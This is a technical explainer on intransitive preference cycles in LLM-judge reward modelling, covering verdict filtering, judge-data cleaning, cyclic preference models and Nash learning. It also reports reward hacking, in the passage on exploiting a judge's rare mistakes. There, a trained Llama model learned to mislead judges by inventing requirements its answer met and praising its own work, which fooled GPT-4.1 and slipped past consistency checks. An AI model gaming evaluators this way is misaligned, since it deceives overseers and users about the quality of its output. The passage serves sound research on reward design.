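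### Removing verdicts that contradict the rest

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues had several models compare every pair in sets of four answers from RewardBench 2. Depending on the model, between 5% and 9% of the sets contained a cycle (5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2). They assume these cycles come mainly from random error, so they remove the verdicts that seem to cause them before computing rewards.

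Their method orders the answers step by step. It puts any answer that beats all the remaining ones in the next free place from the front, and any that loses to all of them in the next free place from the back. If there is no such answer, it puts the one with the most wins minus losses in the next free place from the front. Once the order is complete, it deletes every verdict that contradicts it. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, which GRPO standardises as usual.

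For example, in the group where D wrongly beats A, A and B tie for the most wins minus losses. If the method puts A first, the order is A, B, C, D, and it deletes only the verdict that D beats A. The rewards become 2, 1, −1 and −2, which restores the true order. But if the method puts B first, it deletes the correct verdict that A beats B, and another unlucky tie-break can leave A joint last. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to delete as few verdicts as possible.

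When three equally firm preferences form a cycle, the win rates give each answer the same reward, but this method has to delete one verdict to rank the answers. Since there is no basis for choosing which one to delete, the resulting reward is arbitrary.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user requests, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They ran each method five times and tested the results on Arena-Hard, where a higher score means more wins according to GPT-4.1:

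| Source of the reward | Average score | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 | 0.5 |
| Separate scores | 48.4 | 0.9 |
| Win rates | 51.6 | 1.0 |
| Win rates after deleting random verdicts from cycles | 51.6 | 0.9 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 | 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 | 1.0 |
| Deleting contradictory verdicts | 52.9 | 1.1 |

Deleting contradictory verdicts scored 1.3 points higher than using plain win rates, but the 95% interval is about −0.2 to 2.8. With Qwen3-8B and a different training algorithm, the difference was 0.6 points, with an interval of about −0.7 to 1.9. Deleting contradictory verdicts scored only 0.4 points higher than HodgeRank, which keeps all the verdicts.

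A further experiment gives better evidence of a small improvement. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with four different judge prompts, and their method beat win rates with all four, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The average gain was about 1.2 points, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.9 if the runs were independent. However, one of these prompts was also used in the main experiment, where both methods scored about a point higher, so results from apparently identical set-ups differed by about as much as the gain.

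Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On the first turn of MT-Bench conversations, Qwen3-14B scored 8.06 out of 10 with the method and 7.58 with win rates. On a writing benchmark, the larger model improved by 0.12 points and the smaller one lost 0.02.

The results for the four prompts also show why developers should not choose a judge by its cycle rate alone. The prompt with the fewest cycles (2.3%) was the least accurate (76.8%), and the prompt with the most cycles (6.7%) was the most accurate (85.7%). Liu and colleagues explain that cautious prompts produce more ties, which leave fewer verdicts to form a cycle. The accuracy figures exclude ties, which means the cautious prompt was less accurate even when it chose a winner.

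### Cleaning the data that trains a judge

Developers can also filter the comparisons they use to train the judge itself. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, to compare answers from 14 other models in both orders, then trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate its verdicts.

Their filter finds groups of answers in which a chain of wins and ties leads from every answer to every other. Within each group, it ranks the answers by number of wins and keeps only the verdicts that agree with that ranking. It kept about 80% of the data. When a verdict depended on the order of presentation, the filter often kept only the version that agreed with the ranking, so it probably removed some position bias as well.

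Yu and colleagues tested the trained judges on answers from seven other models:

| Measure, averaged over five training sets | All the data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers caught in an inconsistent group | 64.28% | 50.50% |
| Agreement with human raters | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Correlation with the human ranking of models | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The filter made the judge much more consistent. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect on consistency, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data. But the filter raised the judge's agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage points, or about four of the roughly 650 questions.

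The 64% is not comparable with the 5% to 9% in *Voting with the Graph*. Yu and colleagues count individual answers rather than sets, and they treat order-dependent verdicts as ties. Their measure also flags some patterns of ties that a single scale can produce.

### Consistent mistakes survive the filter

The main objection to these filters is that they remove contradictions but not consistent biases. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, a filter keeps all of its verdicts, and training produces longer answers. Liu and colleagues' method does not target consistent errors, and they give a preference for length as an example.

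A filter can even strengthen a bias. Suppose answers A, B, C and D are 400, 300, 200 and 100 words long, and only D is true. The judge picks the longer answer in every comparison except A against D, where it notices that A is false and picks D. These are the same six verdicts as in the earlier example, in which D beat A by mistake. The smallest change that removes the cycles is again to delete the verdict for D over A, which here is the only correct one.

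Training can also exploit a judge's mistakes that are rare in the original data. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a judge based on Qwen3-8B to reason before comparing answers. The judge agreed with a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, on 94.8% of pairs. They then used its verdicts to train Llama-3.1-8B. On the creative writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, the small Llama model scored 90.8%, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

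The model had learned to mislead judges rather than to write that well. It invented requirements that its own answer met and praised its own work. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. A misleading answer that reliably beats every honest one creates no cycle, so a consistency check would not catch it. People need to read some of the highest-scoring answers during training to find this kind of failure.

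### Models that can represent a cycle

Developers who think a cycle reflects real preferences can use a model that preserves it. The most direct option is a model that reads both answers together and predicts which will win. It can give any probability for each pair, but must make a separate prediction for every pair.

A general preference model is cheaper because it reads each answer once and represents it as a list of numbers, or vector. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give the formula

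log-odds that A beats B = v_Aᵀ W v_B

where v_A and v_B are the two vectors and W is a matrix chosen so that swapping the answers reverses the sign. In the simplest case, each answer is a point on a circle, and the log-odds are proportional to the sine of the angle between the two points. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle. With a scaling factor of 1.6, each beats the next 80% of the time.

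This simple version cannot add a fourth answer that beats all three, because the three sines for any fourth point always sum to zero. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number is enough for every possible cycle. Their solution combines a score with the cyclic part:

log-odds that A beats B = (r_A − r_B) + v_Aᵀ W v_B

A very good answer can now have a high score *r* and beat every member of a cycle.

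Take the three chatbots' win rates from the ranking example, and suppose they now describe three answers: A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80%, and C beats A 60%. The log-odds are 1.39, 1.39 and 0.41. The least-squares method used by HodgeRank splits them as follows:

| Comparison | From the scores | From the cycle | Total log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.33 | 1.06 | 1.39 |
| B over C | 0.33 | 1.06 | 1.39 |
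| C over A | −0.65 | 1.06 | 0.41 |

A model with only one score per answer would lose the cyclic part, which is the larger one here.

Huang and colleagues tested their combined model on RewardBench 2. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base, it averaged 70.95%, compared with 70.10% for single scores and 70.08% for the best purely cyclic version. With the smaller Gemma-2B, the corresponding figures were 57.63%, 55.93% and 56.40%. These gains are small, and the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can find a correct answer, so they are weak evidence that the training data contained real cycles. Huang and colleagues also found that the cyclic part of the model had probably learned some of the ranking, so the two parts weren't fully separate in practice.

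### Training towards an unbeatable mixture

When preferences form a cycle, every answer loses to some other answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy (a set of probabilities for giving each answer) that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that such a policy exists even when preferences are cyclic.

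For the win rates of 80%, 80% and 60%, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of A, B and C in the mixture. Against an opponent that always gives A, B falls 30 points short of an even result and C exceeds it by 10. To break even, the mixture needs

0.1c = 0.3b, so c = 3b

Against an opponent that always gives B, A exceeds an even result by 30 points and C falls 30 short, so

0.3a = 0.3c, so a = c

The equilibrium therefore contains A, B and C in proportions 3, 1 and 3. This mixture's win rate against C, the remaining case to check, is (3 × 40% + 1 × 80% + 3 × 50%) / 7 = 50%.

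Training on Bradley-Terry scores without a penalty would always give A, which has the highest average win rate. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of training follows the Borda count in general. But C beats A in 60% of comparisons, so a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C. The equilibrium avoids that loss, but it gives C in 43% of replies even though C has the lowest average win rate. This may be acceptable if the three answers are jokes for different tastes. If A is the only true answer and the cycle comes from a faulty judge, four in seven of its replies will be false.

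Kim and colleagues also point out that both kinds of training can change abruptly near a tie. If C beat A 51% of the time instead of 60%, the equilibrium would give C in 49% of replies. If C beat A only 49% of the time, A would beat both of the others and the equilibrium would always give A. With 100 comparisons, an observed rate of 60% has a 95% interval from about 50% to 69%, so the data barely show that the equilibrium is a mixture.

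A developer usually cannot solve for the equilibrium directly, because a language model can write too many answers. One method repeatedly shifts probability towards answers with higher win rates against the current policy. If A, B and C start with equal shares, A becomes more common first. C then does better because it beats A, and B later does better because it beats C. The shares can keep cycling, so Huang and colleagues' guarantee applies to the average of all the policies during training, not to the final one.

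Their own version starts with the scores and adds the cyclic part gradually. In the setting they used, the scores have a weight of 2 and the cyclic part a weight of 0 in the first round, and by the fourth the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. With a preference model based on Gemma-2B, the trained model won 46.8% of Arena-Hard comparisons. An existing method that kept the preference model fixed reached 40.9% with single scores and 42.1% with the purely cyclic model. The results were less consistent with Llama-3.1-8B, where the gradual version did worse than the fixed one on MT-Bench in the second round.

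### Why one score is often enough

These methods may be unnecessary if most preferences fit a ranking. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) compare reward-based and Nash training when both penalise moving away from the original language model. They prove that the first step of a standard way of computing the equilibrium is almost the same as training on each answer's average preference if the cyclic part of the preferences is small. Later steps add a correction that shrinks as the cyclic part does. A single score therefore gives nearly the same result as Nash training when cycles are weak compared with the penalty.

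The penalty matters to this result because without it, a tiny change near a tie can switch the equilibrium from a mixture of answers to a single answer. Koriyama and Liang also call the Nash objective pessimistic because it optimizes against the strongest possible opponent. A user who asks a question usually just wants a good answer, and no opponent is choosing another answer to beat it.

The low cycle rates in *Voting with the Graph* support using a single score as the reward, but they come from comparisons between answers of varying quality. Training compares answers from one model, which are often similar, and judges are less consistent on similar answers. Developers should therefore measure cycle rates on answers from the model they are training.

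### Choosing a remedy

Before training, a developer can take a sample of groups, repeat each comparison several times in both orders, and use the results to choose a remedy:

| Result of the repeated comparisons | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The cycle disappears | Repeat the comparisons and average the results, or filter if that costs too much |
| The win rate for a pair stays near 50% | Record a tie or discard the pair |
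| The cycle stays firm, although the question has a correct answer | Discard the verdicts in the cycle and correct the judge or its instructions |
| The cycle stays firm, and the answers suit different tastes | Use a cyclic preference model, or give the answers equal rewards |

Filtering is appropriate only if the deleted verdicts are mostly random errors. The developer can check this by repeating a sample of those comparisons with each pair shown in both orders. If most of the verdicts reverse, the filter is removing noise. If most stay the same, it is removing real preferences or consistent mistakes, and the developer should find out which before training on the rest.

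Even when a set of comparisons has no cycles, the developer needs to check it for bias. The developer can give the judge pairs of equally accurate answers that differ only in length, and other pairs that differ only in style. If the judge keeps choosing the longer answer, the developer needs to change the judge or the question, because repeating or filtering the comparisons will not remove that preference.
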